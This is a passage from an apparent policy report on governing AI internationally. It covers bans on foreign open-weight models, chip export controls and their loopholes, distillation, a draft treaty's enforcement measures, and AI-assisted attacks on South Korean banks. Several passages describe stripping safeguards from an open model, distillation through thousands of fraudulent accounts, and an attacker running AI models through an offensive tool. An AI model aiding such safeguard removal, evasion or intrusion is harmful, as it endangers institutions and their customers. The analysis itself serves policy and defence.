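A company that uses one general model for all these jobs would need several replacements, each with its own contract and maintenance. Members could reduce the disruption by applying the ban first to jobs that already have good narrow tools, and by subsidising tools that cost more than the foreign weights.

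Some replacements for foreign models must be ready before a ban begins. Hugging Face said that using GLM-5.2 after a break-in on its systems let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A security team cannot wait for a regulator to approve a substitute during an attack, so member states would have to vet such teams in advance.

### The argument that restrictions backfire

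In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access without offering governed alternatives can reduce safety. He expects people to use forbidden models secretly or turn to foreign providers, moving their activity to places where nobody can audit it. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey suggests that some employees break workplace bans, but it doesn't measure how much people would have used the tools without a ban.

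American companies' use of Chinese AI rose when Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, which gives his argument some support. Afterwards the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare.

A ban backfires if the use that continues in secret is more dangerous in total than the use officials could monitor before. If a share s of that earlier use continues secretly, and each secret use is k times as dangerous as a monitored one, the ban reduces the total danger only when s × k is less than 1. If 10% of use continues, the ban helps unless secret use is more than ten times as dangerous; if 40% continues, the threshold falls to 2.5 times. Good narrow tools lower s by giving ordinary users less reason to break the rules, so they improve safety and also reduce what users lose under the ban.

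The argument is stronger for hosted models, where providers can keep logs, than for companies that already run open weights on their own machines, because officials cannot monitor that use today and a ban would not make it less visible. Gomes expects more activity to stay open to audit if governments combine restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. That would be harder in poorer countries. He cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A government elsewhere would have to send its users to a monitored service abroad, though it may have hoped open weights would end that kind of dependence.

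### Criminals and private users

Criminals have little reason to obey these rules, and safety training in an open model hardly slows them down. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks with the help of a DeepSeek model was already committing a serious crime, so a ban on using the model would have done little to deter them.

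Duties on cloud companies could still hinder some attackers. A group that wants to run a very large model must buy or rent dozens of chips, and if it rents them, a provider that checks customers' identities and watches for forbidden models might catch it. Attackers could respond by renting chips in an outside state, using a stolen account or choosing a smaller model. As small models improve, more attackers will need only a few chips of their own, and checks on cloud customers will catch fewer of them.

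## Slowing development in states that stay out

Members' rules on which models their own residents may use do not stop laboratories in other states from building new ones. Members can slow these laboratories by withholding chips, access to their own models and the help of their researchers. If that is not enough, they can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. How well these measures work depends heavily on whether China is a member. If it is, the strongest outsiders are countries such as France and South Korea, which depend on members for their AI chips. If China stays out, members face a nuclear power that makes its own chips and could sell them to other outsiders.

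### Chip controls on China since 2022

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Judging by Chinese founders' complaints about chips, the controls have probably kept Chinese training runs smaller, but Chinese companies still publish models only months behind American ones. The chip shortage is also one reason they publish weights. A regime that denied China chips to reduce the supply of open weights could therefore increase that supply, at least for a while.

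Gaps in the rules have also weakened the controls. In October 2023 the bureau barred chip exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered rentals. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies apparently could still rent chips they could not buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

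A second gap opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Reuters reported that, according to former State Department official Chris McGuire, this let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips without a licence. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia’s top chips reach Chinese* cites one anonymous industry source who thought that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad. Even a tenth of that number would be enough for a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. The bureau closed the gap in May 2026 but let data centres keep using the chips they had already installed.

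The United States also relaxed its controls on direct sales. In December 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to China. The chips would first enter the United States for testing and incur a 25% tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026), so the government earns money from the trade it is supposed to restrict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such sales with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register let a seller ship China up to half as many units of a chip as it ships to American users.

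### The 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

The bureau released a rule against remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from China, Macau or 21 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones that share resources or work. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

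The bureau also tried to stop companies from using intermediaries to evade its controls. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is needed even when another company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026) says the supplier must assume the worst if a data centre will not identify its customers. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

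The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The limit therefore equals 12,000,000 / 15,824, or about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. At 40% of full speed for 180 days, these chips would perform

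758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of full speed, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The table uses the lower figure.

| Training scale | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's limit | 10²⁴ | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Largest Chinese runs so far | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Threshold in China's export-control draft | 10²⁶ | 11 years |
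| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | 106 years |

The rental limit suits a regime with a high cap. It would keep a Chinese company from renting enough foreign chips for a record-breaking training run, but would let it train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 every four months without a licence. If members adopted the MIRI draft's cap, they would have to lower the rental limit too.

Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, out of a total that ChinaTalk puts at 2.8 million and the Institute for Progress at 4.6 million. If Chinese supply doubles each year, roughly as the institute expects, losing all the rented chips would set supply back by four to eight months. The delay would be shorter if the bureau grants licences or companies evade the rule. American sales policy could also cancel the delay. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so selling China three million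 H200s, as the Council on Foreign Relations considered, would supply about three times the computing power that the rental rule could remove.

Another weakness is that the rule exempts chips that only run commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media, and an inspector would need good access to tell whether the same chips also train language models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) also raises doubts about the bureau's legal authority. The bureau had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that. Host governments can help make the rule work. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

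If China joined a tool-only regime, the regime's members would have to redirect these chip controls at the states that stayed out. The current rule lists countries under American arms embargoes, so it does not cover French or South Korean companies. Members could easily add France and South Korea to the list, and both countries would find it hard to replace the chips.

### An embargo without limits on research

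The MIRI draft goes further than American law. Under its Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any state outside the agreement. They would also need permission to sell outsiders other chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states, because inspectors would be monitoring how those chips were used. Scher and colleagues say members could ban these rentals too.

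MIRI expects an outside state's chips to wear out and become obsolete under an embargo. If chips last about five years, a state with chips of all ages would lose about a fifth of its stock each year. But if training methods also became three times as efficient each year, what the state could train would still grow 2.4-fold a year (0.8 × 3). The embargo would reduce what it could train only if methods improved less than 1.25-fold a year (1 / 0.8). An embargo therefore needs to be combined with limits on the spread of research. In China's case, the embargo would not shrink the stock of chips, since Huawei adds more every year.

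### Making distillation harder

Outsiders can also learn from members' existing models, although experts disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on this. American developers have tried to prevent this. OpenAI cut off access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies in any country that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. It also requires organisations to verify their identity before using some models. Developers search their logs for signs of distillation, such as many accounts sending similar prompts.

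These measures have not stopped large campaigns. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also have blocked many ordinary customers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and its figures leave out any accounts it failed to detect.

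Identity checks look more promising, because a laboratory would need thousands of convincing customer identities instead of thousands of email addresses. It could still buy data from a real customer. No public study shows how much worse any of these defences made a Chinese model, so members should not count on them to cause a delay of a particular number of months.

The surest defence against distillation is to stop offering general models to foreigners, but members might want to offer that access to persuade reluctant states to join. Members also cannot prevent distillation of the general models whose weights American companies have already published. If China joined, most developers outside the regime would be in countries whose courts could enforce a contract against them. If China stayed out, its laboratories would have much less to fear from a lawsuit.

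### Refusing to help forbidden research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft bans helping forbidden research abroad, including by supervising or publishing it. Scher and colleagues wrote the article broadly to catch projects split between countries. For example, a company in one state might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of those states would have to stop its own part of the project.

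This is plausible because so few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. They propose paying former AI developers to do safer work, and cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. MIRI also wants researchers to know that they could face arrest for banned work even if they move to an outside state, though police could arrest them only if they returned or their new country handed them over.

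If China joined, nearly all the leading laboratories would be in member states, and an outsider would have to recruit people away from them. If China stayed out, its laboratories would already have the staff they need. The rule could still slow the flow of new methods to them and stop American data companies from selling them training environments, which Lambert says reportedly happens.

Restricting publication would be the most burdensome part for members, because it would affect ordinary science. It would also face legal challenges in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The government also restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, but far fewer companies depended on cryptography then than depend on AI now.

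### Sanctions and protective actions

If denial failed, members of the MIRI agreement could impose sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII then allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. A member would need credible evidence that the target was developing superintelligence or was about to start. It would have to try the milder measures first, except in an emergency. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, limit harm to civilians, and end the action once the threat was over.

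These safeguards are weaker than they appear. A single member could act alone, and the Executive Council would review the action only afterwards. The draft also assumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Mistral trained Large 4 with at least ten times the permitted compute, so on a literal reading a member could treat a similar French run as grounds for action. The member would still have to show that its action was necessary and proportionate. The Security Council could do little against France or China, because each has a veto. Members would promise not to treat protective actions as aggression, but a treaty cannot bind an outside state to that promise.

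Members would also have to find the project. Scher and colleagues estimate how large a group of chips must be for intelligence agencies to notice it. The last column of the table shows what each group of chips could train in 180 days.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Chance of finding them | Possible training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 | Probably possible to find | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
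| 1,000 | Unclear | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | Difficult to find | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |

A project slightly too small for intelligence agencies to detect reliably could train a model with more compute than any Chinese training run has used so far. Open-weight developers are easier to find than secret military projects because they usually announce their work. But once a developer has published a model's weights, destroying its data centre would not remove them from circulation.

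The precedents Scher and colleagues cite involve weaker states. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq was bombed in 1998 after it refused to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea built them despite severe sanctions, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites since. These cases suggest that an alliance led by the United States and China could coerce a small state, but they give no reason to think that the United States could treat China in the same way.

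### Deterrence between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and if necessary by striking its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments build data centres away from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

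If China stays out, this proposal fits better than the MIRI draft because it assumes two powerful rivals that can each threaten the other. However, it is a poor way to enforce a tool-only regime. It might deter an enormous project that looked like a bid for superintelligence, but a threat to bomb data centres over another open-weight coding model would not be credible.

Even against an enormous project, the threat of sabotage has to be very reliable. Suppose that a government would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if others sabotaged it. It will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is greater than G / (G + L). If it values success at nine times the possible loss, that chance must be above 90% to deter it. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might value success even more. Evidence that convinced it that superintelligence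 would probably escape its control could strengthen deterrence as much as better weapons, because G would fall and a much lower chance of sabotage would be enough.

### Whether coercion would backfire

The main objection to all these tools is that they need a coalition much stronger than the outsider. MIRI largely accepts this, since it says that getting countries with very large numbers of advanced chips to join is vital. Its plan might stop a project in South Korea but not one in China.

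Critics also argue that denying chips to China pushes it to make its own. Chinese companies that cannot buy from NVIDIA buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei's factories would remain even if American policy changed. Supporters of the controls can reply that China was already trying to copy the whole supply chain, and that Huawei's output is still a small fraction of NVIDIA's. Both arguments have some force, which is a reason for members to guard chipmaking equipment and advanced memory more strictly than finished chips. Scher and colleagues take a similar view of trade between members, because a chip is useful for a few years but a factory can keep making chips for many.

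Pressure may also make governments less willing to join. South Korea's vice science minister has already cited other countries' export controls as a reason to build a Korean model. MIRI answers that a state can end the pressure by joining, since members may own and make chips under supervision. A South Korean government might accept that bargain, but Beijing has more reason to doubt it because American politicians describe the same controls as a way to win. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said the rental rule would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race". Chinese officials would be more likely to believe that the controls were about safety if the United States had limited its own training and published its terms for lifting the controls.

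The gravest risk of enforcing limits on states that stay out is war. MIRI replies that an unaligned superintelligence would be even worse than nuclear war, and Scher and colleagues think that explicit rules would deter states and so make an attack less likely to be needed. But a government that does not share MIRI's view of the danger would see a strike on its data centres as an ordinary act of war and might retaliate. Members that only want to protect jobs or reduce cybercrime could not justify that risk. Without China, a coalition would do better to leave threats of force out of its rules and use chip controls, which might gain it some months. It should also keep trying to bring China in.

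## Adjusting the regime when coverage stays partial

If recruitment and chip controls leave some capable developers outside the regime, one of them may publish a general model stronger than any that members allow, perhaps within about a year. The agreement should specify in advance what happens then. Otherwise members may have to choose between keeping a limit that outsiders ignore and abandoning the agreement.

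Third parties have helped to end an arms agreement before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Finke recounts that when the United States withdrew in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, which had never been parties to it.

Members of a tool-only regime could raise their ceiling when an outside model passes it, or keep the ceiling but exempt defensive work. They could also make their restraint depend on whether others show restraint, or agree to limits that expire on a fixed date.

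### How members would know that a model has passed the ceiling

A clause that mentions only compute could miss an outside model that overtakes the members' own. Suppose an outside developer with better methods uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that outperforms everything members have built under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Members could match it without a higher cap if they used the developer's methods, but a ban on capability research might stop them from doing so. The clause should therefore compare how outside and member models perform on tests that members choose in advance.

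Those tests are imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 covered 11 points, which is about 18 months of progress if outsiders improve at half the leaders' former pace. Members could reduce false alarms by requiring consistent results from several tests, some of them secret, on the tasks that worry them most.

The trigger should also cover models that outsiders offer only as a hosted service. If only published weights counted, a state that wanted to keep members restrained could build a stronger model and sell access to it without lifting the members' limits. Article XIII of the MIRI draft lets the coalition's technical body test models that members have declared and use the results to revise the thresholds, but it has no similar provision for outside models. Adding one would be easy for open weights, because anyone can test them.

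### Letting the ceiling follow outside models

Under a moving ceiling, members may build models as capable as the best outside one. Their companies would then have less reason to demand that members withdraw, because they would never have to stay behind a free foreign model for long. But the least cautious state would set the ceiling for everyone. Because a more capable foreign model would raise the ceiling, a company that wanted it raised might exaggerate such a model's abilities or quietly help to build one.

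A ceiling that rises with outside releases keeps any outsider's lead short. That discourages a state that wants to stay ahead, but a state that wants the limits gone can raise them by publishing stronger models. The ceiling also needs a maximum that no outside release can change. Without one, a regime meant to prevent superintelligence could keep raising its ceiling to match outsiders until it permitted superintelligence.

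The MIRI draft lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, revise compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires both the United States and China to agree. Scher and colleagues mainly discuss revising thresholds in response to better training methods, which would usually mean lowering them, but the text does not rule out raising them. If the Director-General raised the threshold enough to permit a 10²⁶-FLOP run, a member with 100,000 H100s could complete one in 29 days at 40% of full speed, so it might finish before the Council voted. The emergency power should therefore only allow the Director-General to lower a threshold.

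### Keeping the ceiling but exempting defenders

Under a fixed ceiling, an outsider gains no influence over the rules by releasing a stronger model, but it does gain a lead that lasts as long as members comply. That lead would hurt members' companies, which would push harder for withdrawal with each foreign release.

Exemptions for defensive work reduce part of that disadvantage. If the foreign model has open weights, vetted security teams can download it and run it on monitored machines, so no member has to train a new model. If the outsider offers only hosted access, members might need to train an equivalent.

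The MIRI draft's exceptions to its training limits do not mention cyber defence. The Director-General could add an exception for it, but either the United States or China could veto the decision, so China could block a model that American hospitals wanted for protection. Writing the exception into the treaty would avoid that veto.

Any exemption also gives developers a reason to call their work defensive. Security teams often test a network by simulating an attack on it, and a criminal can use the same software for a real attack. The exemption should therefore depend on who runs the model and under what supervision, not on the developer's stated purpose.

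### Making restraint conditional

Members could instead promise to stay below the ceiling only while named outside states do the same. Whether this deters an outsider depends on how much it would lose by falling behind again. Suppose that members' limits have three years left to run and that an outsider gains 10 a month while it leads (invented figures). If the ceiling is fixed, the outsider would gain 360 by exceeding it. If the promise is conditional, members might overtake the outsider after six months. The outsider would then have gained only 60 and would spend the other 30 months behind. It would do better to stay below the ceiling if it lost more than 2 a month while behind.

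This would probably work better on a government hoping to dominate AI than on a company that publishes weights to become known. Such a company is often behind already, so it loses little by falling behind again. An outsider also cannot recall weights it has published, so members can only offer to restore their limits if it stops releasing stronger models.

The condition makes joining less risky for members, but it also gives members who regret joining a reason to look for breaches. Letting members match the outside model would do less damage than ending all their limits at once.

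A withdrawal clause has a similar effect, although each member decides for itself whether to use it. Finke recommends one only because he assumes an outside state could develop frontier AI. His four-month notice period suits members that want to stay ahead of an outside state, while the twelve-month period in the MIRI draft suits a coalition that intends to stop one.

A notice period can also give governments time to change their minds. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many states still do not accept that withdrawal as valid.

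### Setting an expiry date

Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the limits. If members had not accepted any conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse.

He rates a fixed term highly for precedent and ease of checking, but poorly for accuracy, because a date doesn't measure whether AI has become safer. A government may find a temporary sacrifice easier to accept, but if its companies expected the limits to end, they could spend the last year buying chips and preparing training runs. Everyone with a financial interest would know when to lobby. Outside developers would know the date too, and one close to the ceiling might hurry to win customers before members' companies returned.

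Renewal does not guarantee compliance either. In early 2021, the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

Partial coverage also makes one of the conditions Finke considers for relaxing the limits, a period without AI-related incidents, less reliable. He warns that someone could cause incidents on purpose to keep the limits in place. Ordinary criminals using capable models from outside the regime could have the same effect without intending to.

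### A release in year two

Suppose members freeze their general models and the best outside model starts 8 points behind on Epoch's index. If outsiders gain 7.5 points a year, half the leaders' former pace, one of them would pass the ceiling after about 13 months. By the end of year five, the best outside model would be 29 points above the original ceiling. Without the regime, the leaders would have gained 75 points over the same five years.

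| Design | What members may do after month 13 | Position at the end of year five |
|---|---|---|
| Moving ceiling | Match the outside model once testers confirm its level | Members' ceiling has risen by 29 points |
| Fixed ceiling with exemptions | Let vetted defenders use the model | Other users in member states are 29 points behind |
| Conditional restraint, with four months' notice | Resume unrestricted development in month 17 | Members' best models have gained about 54 points if they return to their former pace |
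| Five-year term without early exit | Nothing new | Members are 29 points behind when they decide whether to renew |

The moving ceiling works better than its reputation suggests, because it still keeps the world's best models 46 points below where they would otherwise be. But that result depends on outsiders staying slow. If copying members' new models let outsiders return to full pace, the ceiling would rise by about 59 points. Members could reduce this risk by matching outside models without exceeding them.

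Under the MIRI draft, a member that gave notice in month 13 would remain bound until month 25, and the first review conference would meet only after three years. The Council could amend the text earlier if the United States and China agreed. If they did not, the members' main response would be to pressure the outside developer, which would help little once the weights were public.

Members that mainly want to limit commercial use should prefer the fixed ceiling, because they can still enforce their own rules against companies after a foreign release. It also suits members worried about misuse, if defenders have their exemption. None of the four designs can prevent superintelligence if outsiders keep improving their AI, though a slowly moving ceiling would delay it more than a return to open competition would.

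### Using the time before a release

Defences have to work whichever model an attacker uses and wherever it came from. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws, its developer can give security teams early access so they can fix many of those flaws before an open model has the same ability. Hospitals and banks can use the same months to test backups and practise working without their main systems.

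A freeze would eventually end this early warning. Defenders would already have seen the abilities of outside models below the ceiling, but models above it might have new ones. In the example, members would have 13 months to prepare for known abilities and little or no warning of new ones. This is an argument for letting a small, supervised project stay slightly ahead of outsiders. But the project would be a target for theft and would continue the kind of development that a strict regime exists to stop.

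Some defences control a physical step instead of the software. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This could stop someone who had used a foreign model to design a dangerous sequence, but only if suppliers in states outside the regime screened their orders too.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence would be enough, because they expect AI to enable some attacks that are cheap to carry out and practically impossible to defend against, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage for a while. This is a good reason not to replace limits on training with defence, but a weaker reason to neglect defence when members cannot bind every developer.

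### The South Korean bank breaches

From 30 September to early November 2026, 37 South Korean financial companies reported 40 data leaks, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). Attackers also stole about 1 billion won ($745,000), though customers' money was safe. The regulator said the leaked records did not include customers' names. But The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026) reports that at least one of the companies, Daishin Securities, had already said its leak included names.

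The American security company CrowdStrike linked intrusions at several firms to an attacker who used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China for testing computer defences. ARTEX connects to separate AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek (The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*). The attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

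CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It did not connect the attacks to a known group, and nothing in its findings implicates the Chinese government. VietTimes' *Ngành tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng quy mô lớn* points out that no one has confirmed that ARTEX played a part in all 40 incidents. "DeepSeek-powered" therefore fairly describes some of the breaches, but not the whole wave.

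It is unclear from published accounts whether the attacker ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights or through a hosted service that could have closed the account. Either way, a South Korean ban on DeepSeek would hardly have affected someone who apparently worked from China through a server in Hong Kong. Stopping the release in China might have done more, but the attacker was also using American products. A cap on new training would not have helped, because all these models were already available.

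National borders matter more when police try to catch the attacker. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes another group, accused of stealing 8.2 million records from South Korean organisations. Its alleged ringleader began using AI extensively only in August 2026. Police caught all seven suspects within four months of opening the case. If the bank attacker is in China, South Korean police need China's help, which a regime that included China could require it to give.

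The breaches also show how uneven defences can be. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that three of the banks had spent a total of nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before, but the attackers looked for less protected systems around the banks' core networks. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October. If nine in ten of those firms fixed their problems, 13 would still have deficiencies, and automated tools make it easier to search for such firms.

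*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean authorities have considered easing rules that separate financial companies' networks, so the companies can use AI for defence. More connections could also give attackers new ways in.
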